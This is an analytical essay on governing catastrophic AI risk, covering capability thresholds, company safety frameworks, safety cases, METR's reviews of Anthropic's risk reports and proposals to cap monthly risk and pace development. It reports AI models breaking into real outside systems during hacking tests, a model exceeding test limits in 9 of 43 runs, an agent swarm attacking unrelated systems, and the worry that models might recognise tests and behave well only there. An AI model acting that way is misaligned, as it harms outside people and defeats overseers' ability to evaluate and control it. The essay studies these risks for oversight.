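In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that if AI might cause human extinction, international law already requires states to regulate its development, even though scientists disagree about the probability. They contend that precaution is a general principle of international law, which would make it binding even without a treaty on AI. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which they read as requiring states to protect people from threats as well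 as not to kill them. At the time, they found no regulation that directly addressed extinction. Some laws and codes now cover catastrophic risks from AI, but none of those described so far creates such a general duty on states.

The legal status of precaution is the most doubtful part of their case, and they acknowledge that its exact legal meaning remains in dispute. A treaty requires EU environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle, but the United States has opposed the word "principle" in international declarations because it may imply a binding rule. The Rio text uses the word "approach" and covers environmental damage, so extending it to AI needs a separate argument.

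Druzin and colleagues also rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction is above zero, which is too low a standard because almost any activity would meet it. The surveys of AI researchers they cite are better support because they suggest many experts take the threat seriously. Even if courts accepted the duty to regulate, that would not settle how strict the rules should be. One state might require companies to publish safety plans while another banned the most advanced models, and both could say they had regulated. A duty on all states could reduce the danger that a rival deploys first, but only if the rival's government complied.

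Other writers use precaution to protect AI systems from people. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) builds on the rule that people should take into account any realistic possibility that an animal is sentient, meaning that it can have good or bad experiences. That rule influenced a British animal welfare law in 2022. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue for giving some AI systems limited legal agency. But *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) draws on the precautionary principle to argue that risks to human society should come first.

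These papers disagree about which harm calls for precaution, and the principle alone does not settle the question. The principle is supposed to protect any AI with a significant probability of sentience, but *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that researchers do not agree on what would count as evidence of sentience. They therefore cannot say with confidence whether a given system qualifies. Any precautionary rule that requires a minimum probability, including one about AI catastrophe, has this problem when evidence is poor.

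### The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline

*Beyond Remediation*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a way of matching responses to harms according to whether anyone can undo them. It counts a harm as irreversible if nobody can restore the affected person or system to "functional equivalence" within a period that matters for policy. A harm crosses what the preprint terms the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline if it also damages trust or the standing of institutions in many settings, and spreads faster than anyone can correct it. There are four responses:

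| Harm | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People can repair it | Ordinary remedies, such as penalties and model updates | A fault that an update can fix |
| It is irreversible but local | Strict liability, under which the responsible party pays even if it was not careless | A false accusation that ruins one person's reputation |
| It crosses the Baseline | Safeguards built in beforehand | Synthetic misinformation that changes what large populations believe |
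| AI causes it by working as intended | Economic policy, such as retraining | Clerical workers losing their jobs to automation |

The safeguards for harms that cross the Baseline are traceable human oversight, limits on how uncertain an AI system may be when it makes some decisions, features that slow users down and prompt them to think, and records of where content came from. *Beyond Remediation* presents the scheme as an addition to existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI framework.

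A precautionary rule for irreversible harm is sound in principle, because penalties and updates cannot repair such harm. It also gives regulators options between allowing and banning a technology. But "irreversible" is hard to define. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves on. The test of functional equivalence helps, but people may still disagree about whether a society has recovered if it lost trust in its newspapers and later regained some of it.

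For catastrophic risks, the conditions seem both too narrow and incomplete. An engineered pandemic could kill millions and spread too fast to contain, but on a strict reading it would not cross the Baseline unless it also damaged trust or institutions. The proposed safeguards suit misinformation and automated decisions much better than a model that can help someone make a weapon. In Steel's terms, the scheme describes the harm and the response but sets no level of evidence. A regulator would have to judge in advance whether a harm was likely enough to justify costly safeguards, and the conditions do not cover how to do this.

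Faulty behaviour may be just as hard to distinguish from intended behaviour. A model that writes persuasive falsehoods on request is doing what its user wants, yet the scheme treats the resulting misinformation as a product failure.

The Baseline has had very little scrutiny. Sciety, a website that collects reviews of preprints, shows no reviews or discussion of it. A simple test would be to give several assessors the same list of harms and see whether they choose the same responses.

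## Staged mitigation tied to capability thresholds

The danger from a technology often depends on how powerful it has become, so a single decision to allow or ban it will be too strict at first or too loose later. With staged mitigation, people decide in advance which safeguards apply at each level of capability or use, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. Biologists used this approach for decades before AI companies adopted it.

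### Biosafety levels and gene drives

In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes could spread disease. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced this halt with a scale that required stronger containment for riskier experiments, though they still wanted to defer the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scale into rules in 1976. Some experiments required both a secure laboratory and bacteria so weakened that no more than 1 in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. As evidence of safety built up, the institutes relaxed many of the rules.

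Laboratories use four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers microbes that rarely harm healthy adults and requires little beyond good laboratory practice. Level 3 covers germs that can kill people who breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and adds controlled entry and air that flows inward. Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, adds sealed suits or cabinets. A laboratory usually knows which germ it has and can look up the level, whereas an AI developer has to test each new model to find out what it can do.

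Gene drives are harder to contain. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to more than half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals. Researchers hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria. In a 2016 report, the US National Academies recommended testing gene drives in phases, building on the World Health Organization's guidance for genetically modified mosquitoes.

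| Phase | What researchers do | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Study caged insects indoors | Yes, by killing the insects |
| Confined field trial | Use outdoor cages or an isolated site | Yes, if none escape |
| Staged open release | Release insects in the wild, in a small area first | Only if the drive is designed to die out |
| Wide use | Monitor the effects | Probably not |

The important boundary is between the second and third phases. A self-sustaining drive may spread from a few insects, so a small open release is not much safer than a large one. Researchers have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but this would leave altered genes behind.

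AI development has a similar boundary. A company can switch off a model in its own data centre. It can also withdraw a model that customers reach through an online interface, although it can't undo attacks they have already used it to carry out. Nobody can recall the weights once the company publishes them or a thief copies them. A model that could copy itself to outside computers might cross the boundary before anyone decided to release it.

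### From a named threat to a release decision

AI companies' procedures differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. The developer names a threat, such as a novice making a known biological weapon with a model's help.
2. It sets a capability threshold, such as a certain amount of help beyond what novices can get from other sources.
3. It tests the model, for example by comparing how well novices do parts of the work with and without it.
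4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards assigned to that level, such as filters on dangerous questions and better protection against theft.
5. It tries to defeat its own safeguards and judges the residual risk.
6. It releases the model, restricts it or stops.

In April 2026, Anthropic chose to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

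An if-then commitment is a promise to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular threshold. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can both support one, because it requires little until such a model exists. But the commitment is only as good as the match between the threshold and the safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how to derive both from a risk tolerance, the most risk that society is willing to accept.

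Staged mitigation can use two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator tracks danger, usually through a test of the model's abilities, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. In a fictional example, a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The developer must then protect the model to "security level 3", on a five-level scale for protection against theft, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

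Any two of the three quantities determine the third. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance of disaster per year, and a model without safeguards would carry a 4% chance. The safeguards must then remove at least three quarters of the risk. For a model that would carry 10%, they must remove nine tenths. If the best available safeguards remove only three quarters, the developer can't build a model that would carry more risk than the first. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because few safeguards work against the worst risks. They want developers to pause development when the required safeguards aren't available.

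They also treat the risk tolerance as a budget to divide among different dangers. A company that wants to improve its model's coding could accept more risk from cyberattacks, but it would then have to accept less from other dangers. It would choose its tests by questioning experts, much as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks. It should also watch for signs outside the company, such as more criminals using AI. The company can do most of this work before training, when there is less pressure to meet a release date.

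The weak point is estimating risk from a test score, which Campos and colleagues concede is still difficult. In the cyberattack models described earlier, estimates of the added risk from human experts and a language model sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. If the risk without safeguards could be either 4% or 40%, then meeting a 1% tolerance could require safeguards that let through no more than 1 in 4 disasters, or no more than 1 in 40. A developer that underestimated the risk could therefore meet its if-then commitment exactly and still exceed its tolerance several times over.

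### How far below the danger level to set the trigger

A developer that acts only when a test shows a dangerous ability will act too late if the model improves between tests or the test misses some of what it can do. The trigger therefore has to sit below the danger level by at least

margin = (points gained per month × months between tests) + points a test may miss

Suppose scores rise by 4 points a month, the company tests every 3 months, and a test may underestimate ability by up to 10 points. The trigger must then be at least 4 × 3 + 10 = 22 points below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. If that level is 80, the trigger must be no higher than 58. A model that scores 57 might really be at 67, and it could reach 79 by the next test. With a trigger at 70, a model that scored 69 might really be at 79. It would then become dangerous in about a week, nearly three months before the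 next test.

If safeguards take two months to build, the model could gain another 8 points after the test, which raises the margin to 30. Testing every month instead would bring the margin back to 22. Halving the number of points a test may miss would lower it by another 5.

The formula assumes steady progress. If progress doubled to 8 points a month, the margin would have to grow from 22 points to 34, and a company that used last year's rate would set its trigger too high. A single training run might also raise the score by 30 points at once. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to space tests by the computing power used in training as well as by time. They also want tests to produce an upper bound on a model's ability, and testers to try at least as hard as attackers would to draw that ability out.

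A wide margin also has drawbacks. Stronger safeguards will apply to some models that are still harmless, and a company whose model hits the trigger has a reason to argue that the danger level was set too low. A trigger also can't work on a test where the model already gets full marks, because the model could become much more able without its score changing. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research and development (R&D).

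### Several safeguards at once

No AI safeguard is reliable enough to depend on alone, so developers use several. Campos and colleagues sort them into three groups. Containment keeps a model from being stolen or escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters and checks on customers, limit misuse and accidents. Assurance processes would provide positive evidence that a model capable of harm will not cause it, but in early 2025 nobody had shown one that gave strong guarantees for language models.

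Layers of safeguards can greatly reduce a risk. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, a filter catches 95% of the rest, and staff who review accounts stop half of what remains. If the layers fail independently, 1 dangerous request in 400 gets through, compared with 1 in 20 without the filter.

A safeguard can fail because nobody has switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap of this kind that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters were a main part of the safeguards that Anthropic had introduced in May 2025 for more dangerous models. The company didn't notice the gap for most of a year, although exposure was limited because contractors are a much smaller group than the public.

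A company that measured its filters' performance only while they were running would have missed the problem, so a control indicator also has to measure coverage. Even average coverage can mislead. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests it checks, but checks only 98% of traffic, catches about 93% overall, yet it stops none of the requests from an attacker who finds the unchecked 2%.

### Three company frameworks

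Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The table compares the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | Main threats | Response | When the company would stop |
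|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, automated R&D, misaligned models | Safeguards and regular public reports that argue how high the risk is | No promise to stop on its own |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" ability requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" ability requires them during development | At "Critical", until it has specified good enough safeguards |
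| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated R&D, misaligned models | A safety case before release, and for some R&D abilities before large-scale internal use | Release waits until the company accepts the remaining risk |

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The frameworks overlap most on biological weapons and automated research. Anthropic did not rate the threat of cyberattacks in its August 2026 report, although it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

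Anthropic's policy changed the most. The first version, from 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels" modelled on biosafety levels and committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The February 2026 version dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also found its thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic added that some of the strongest security measures were beyond what one company could achieve.

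Critics saw this as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected to the loss of the commitments and to a second document, the "frontier compliance framework", which he described as weaker and as having nothing binding on internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos. In *Time* magazine, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a different worry, that without fixed thresholds danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

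Anthropic's argument about competitors is a reasonable objection to an unconditional pause, but it doesn't answer Painter's worry. A company could drop the promise to stop and still set the points at which it must add safeguards or explain itself. The old promise was weaker than it looked, since Anthropic abandoned it as its models approached the harder thresholds. Koh and Sanguanmoo's work on speed limits shows the value of rules that nobody will want to abandon later. Companies may also slow down without having promised to. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. But outsiders could not have predicted those decisions from a published rule.

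### Scoring the frameworks

Two months before Anthropic's change, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

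A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though companies can copy other industries there. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysis is a different kind of problem, since the best company practices would still leave out most of what the criteria ask for. It covers the link between test scores and risk, for which good methods hardly exist. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. For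 loss of control over AI, companies mostly described research plans instead of safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues found that many important promises were vague. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", often without saying who would make the final decision. This leaves room for judgement, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its word. The law may encourage such wording, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a promise only to consider a pause is hard to violate.

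The scores rate companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues say they checked only whether a commitment was present, without assessing its quality, and that scoring involved judgement. The benchmark came from Campos and colleagues, and both teams worked mainly at SaferAI, so the organisation was grading companies against its own proposal. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the specific gaps, which anyone can check against the quotations.

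### Arguments in place of fixed triggers

When tests can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer needs another reason to think it is safe. A safety case presents that reason as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator, who knows the platform best, has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

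For AI, Stelling and colleagues describe three main kinds of argument:

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: it could, but the safeguards would prevent the harm.
- Alignment: it could, but it is unlikely to try.

An inability argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. The developer must then rely on safeguards that people can defeat, or on claims about what a model would do in situations nobody has tested.

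Companies use the same kind of reasoning in their risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic now publishes such reports regularly. The February 2026 report rated the risk from misalignment as very low, and the August report, which covers models up to mid-July, raised it to low.

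The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the models probably can't do much harm without anyone noticing, and that they are "very unlikely" to have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If one did, the company considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from the claim that no such misalignment exists. For example, if "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would not prevent a catastrophe is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. If the first figure should have been 10%, the result is 4%.

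Anthropic supports the claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. Using all four is better than relying on one, but a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine several at once. The report lists this among its limitations, along with the chance that abilities will change suddenly as models grow.

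The report also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Software that reviews a model's actions hours later may be enough for mistakes people can repair, but irreversible actions have to be blocked before they happen.

Safety cases can fail because their writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious hazards. The obvious remedy is to have an outsider with reason to disagree review the safety case.

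### METR's review of Anthropic's report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, which makes them a useful test of whether an argument can replace a trigger. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. They reached that view mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which is known in safety cases as an inability argument. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or the way Anthropic had trained the models.

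They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which is a more serious criticism than it may seem. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. A good assessment might mistake a high risk for a low one 10% of the time and correctly report a low risk 95% of the time. If it reports a low risk, the chance that the risk is high falls to about 3%. But if the assessment would mistake a high risk for a low one 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 19%, so the outsider learns almost nothing from the report, even if it is correct.

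After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could judge the reasoning but not check most of the facts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

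METR's reviews of the sections on automated R&D follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk from the models in the February report was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Given only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate R&D in an important field.

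METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold cannot work as an automatic trigger if no one is sure whether a model has crossed it, which is partly why Anthropic turned to arguments. The finding also gives some support to Painter's worry, since the risk rating remained low even though the models may already have crossed the threshold.

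Reviewers have since gained more access. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic had no veto over their risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

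Cotra points out that companies do not yet make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody agrees on how to measure the risk. A good score on an alignment test may show only that the model learned to pass it during training. More access helps reviewers find errors, but they would still lack an agreed way to measure the risk.

A company could combine the two approaches by setting the scores at which it must make a new argument that its model is safe. Google DeepMind's framework does something like this, because it requires a safety case when a model reaches a capability level. The score then only has to be high enough to suggest that the old argument may no longer hold, which is easier to establish than that the model is dangerous.

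### Powerful models inside the company

Most thresholds first took effect at public release. That made sense when the main worry was misuse by customers, but a company's own staff use a model before its release, often with fewer safeguards. Anthropic estimates, in a figure Mowshowitz repeats, that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Even if a model is never released, it could sabotage that work or weaken its successors' safeguards if it is misaligned, and a thief could steal its weights.

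A threshold checked only before release would never apply to a model that stays internal. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release and described as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest model available to customers at the time. Waiting until release to test also increases the safety margin needed for models that do come out. If tests took place only at releases six months apart, the margin in the earlier example would rise from 22 points to 34.

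Testing can cause harm too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had put them online. The safeguards for released models were off, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

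The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access when testing it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. These incidents are a good reason to contain an untested AI model while testers are still finding out what it does, as biologists do with a germ.

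Some companies now check models earlier. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal use, and Google DeepMind requires a safety case before large-scale internal use of models with some advanced R&D abilities. California's law also requires frameworks to cover internal use. Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that a company can cover internal use without committing to much.

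Another option is to assess the whole company at regular intervals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without permission. In a later progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than assessing a single model at its public release. Periodic assessments cover models that are never released, and a company can't postpone an assessment by delaying a release. They can still miss a model that staff start using soon after an assessment ends.

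Early checks matter more as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models of July 2026 were not capable enough. That reason does not apply to much stronger models, which a company's own staff would be the first to use.

Holding back a release prevents customers from misusing a model and gives the company time to improve its safeguards. But it does little against theft or sabotage, and it gives outsiders less chance to discover problems. To cover theft and sabotage, a threshold has to apply before the company's own staff start using the model, when testers have had the least time to find out what it can do.

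## Limits on risk per month and the pace of development

Capability thresholds set the safeguards a company needs at each level of AI ability, but they don't limit how fast the company may move from one level to the next. Several proposals from 2026 would add such a limit, either by slowing development or by capping the risk a company may run each month, which limits the hazard rate.

### How monthly risk accumulates

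Analysts find the total hazard, H, by adding up the hazard rate over time. The probability of a catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e⁻ᴴ

At 1% a month, the cumulative hazard H is 0.18 after 18 months and 0.30 after 30 months, so the probability of catastrophe is about 16.5% after 18 months and 26% after 30. The probability is lower than H because the catastrophe can happen only once. The difference is small at low hazard rates and grows as the rate rises. A rate of 1.2 a month, for example, means a 70% chance of catastrophe within the month.

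A monthly cap on risk limits total risk only if the number of months is also limited. Slower development adds months, so it can raise the total even if every month stays within the cap.

How the pace of development affects risk depends on where the danger comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. Gan defines state hazard as the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world. This danger grows with every month the model is there. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes.

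Suppose a developer moves up ten levels of capability. In one case, each step up adds a hazard of 1% and each month adds 0.2%. In the other, each step adds 0.2% and each month adds 1%.

| Main source of danger | One month per level | Two months per level | Two months per level, with research that halves every hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 11% | 13% | 7% |
| Time | 11% | 20% | 10% |

In this example, halving the pace of development raises the risk slightly when most of the danger comes from each new step in development, and a lot when most of it comes from the passage of time. A pause also adds risk, because the current model stays in use. Slowing down reduces risk in the example only if people use the extra time to make models safer. It would also reduce risk directly if rushing made each step more dangerous, but the example doesn't include that effect.

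### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published four options for the US government in August 2026. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes them roughly in order of difficulty:

1. A temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power, or compute, on serving customers.
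2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so they would gain little by passing off other research as safety research.
3. A delay, perhaps nine months, before a company may use a new model for AI research.
4. A cap on existential risk, such as 1% per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

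The group thinks the cap would be best if the government ran it well, because it rewards slowing down only where that reduces risk. A company could also meet the cap by choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the cap is the option most open to abuse, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

The 1% figure comes from a worked example about the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The example assumes that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies at 1% a month each would reach a total risk of about 42% in 18 months, close to that target. But if the cap stretched the period to 30 months, the total would reach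 about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a cap of about 0.57% a month for each company.

The AI Futures Project concedes that a risk of 1% a month is enormously high in one sense. It works out to about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is almost 14,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures in American aviation, and the outcome would be far worse.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei, who heads one of the companies that these limits would restrict, also wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on these models could greatly reduce the risk.

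Two developments convinced Amodei. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

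His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds a proposal for legal limits on how fast AI is used to improve AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

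In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the company's commitment to wait 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop instead of slowing down a little. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI will reach a critical level after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, would add 12 to 18 months, which is much closer to Amodei's goal.

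### What to measure

To limit the pace of AI development, a regulator needs a way to measure progress. Training compute is easy to count, and the EU's AI Act already uses it to identify the most capable models, but it may be a poor guide to what a model can do. In a December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some were among the most capable models of their time, although the very strongest may have used more.

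A cap at 10²⁶ operations would therefore have allowed most of them. A fixed cap also becomes looser as methods improve. If the compute needed for the same result fell to a third each year, the cap would allow the equivalent of nine times as much compute after two years. Many proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters, but backslashN (2026) concludes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that if dangerous models need so little compute, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be able to train them.

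Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

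Kaplan sees three problems with such a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 lists in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026):

- It misses the progress that comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Companies can make the loss look worse at almost no cost, without making the model any weaker.
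- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an even starker comparison, in which GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but GPT-4o scored only 127. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) rates a limit on loss as better than nothing but worse than other options. It points out that a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text less well but could still be extremely capable.

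A limit on capability would avoid some of these problems, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI ability has equal units. A rise from 127 to 137 may be a much bigger or smaller advance than a rise from 137 to 147, so nobody can say exactly what step hazard "per unit of capability" means. It is easier to tell whether progress is speeding up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

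Another option is to measure what companies do with their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job they run and let auditors check the records. In its example, the share of compute for capability research falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company held to 20% might be using 26%, and the AI Futures Project's 5% could more than double to 11%.

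Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends counting doubtful cases as capability research and ignoring work that uses little compute. This would make cheating harder but would also restrict some useful safety work.

No single measure covers both speed and danger. Kaplan would add three other measures to loss: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly proposes tracking the share of research led by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute.

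### A cap on risk and a deadline

Gan models whether a government can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to limit how far development falls behind schedule. The second promise matters because a rival may overtake a country that waits too long.

In the model, a lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Total compute doubles every six months, and capability research speeds up as models improve because they help with it. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that lowers the hazard of every later model:

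hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e⁻ˢ

When safety research gets its usual 5% of compute, each month of it lowers all later hazard by 8.3%. Putting all compute into safety gives it 20 times as much, but the lab learns only 2.74 times as fast because of diminishing returns. The hazard then halves every 2.9 months.

Gan sets the cap at 4.92% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap takes 5.8 halvings, which would require at least 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety research. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the year that the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up.

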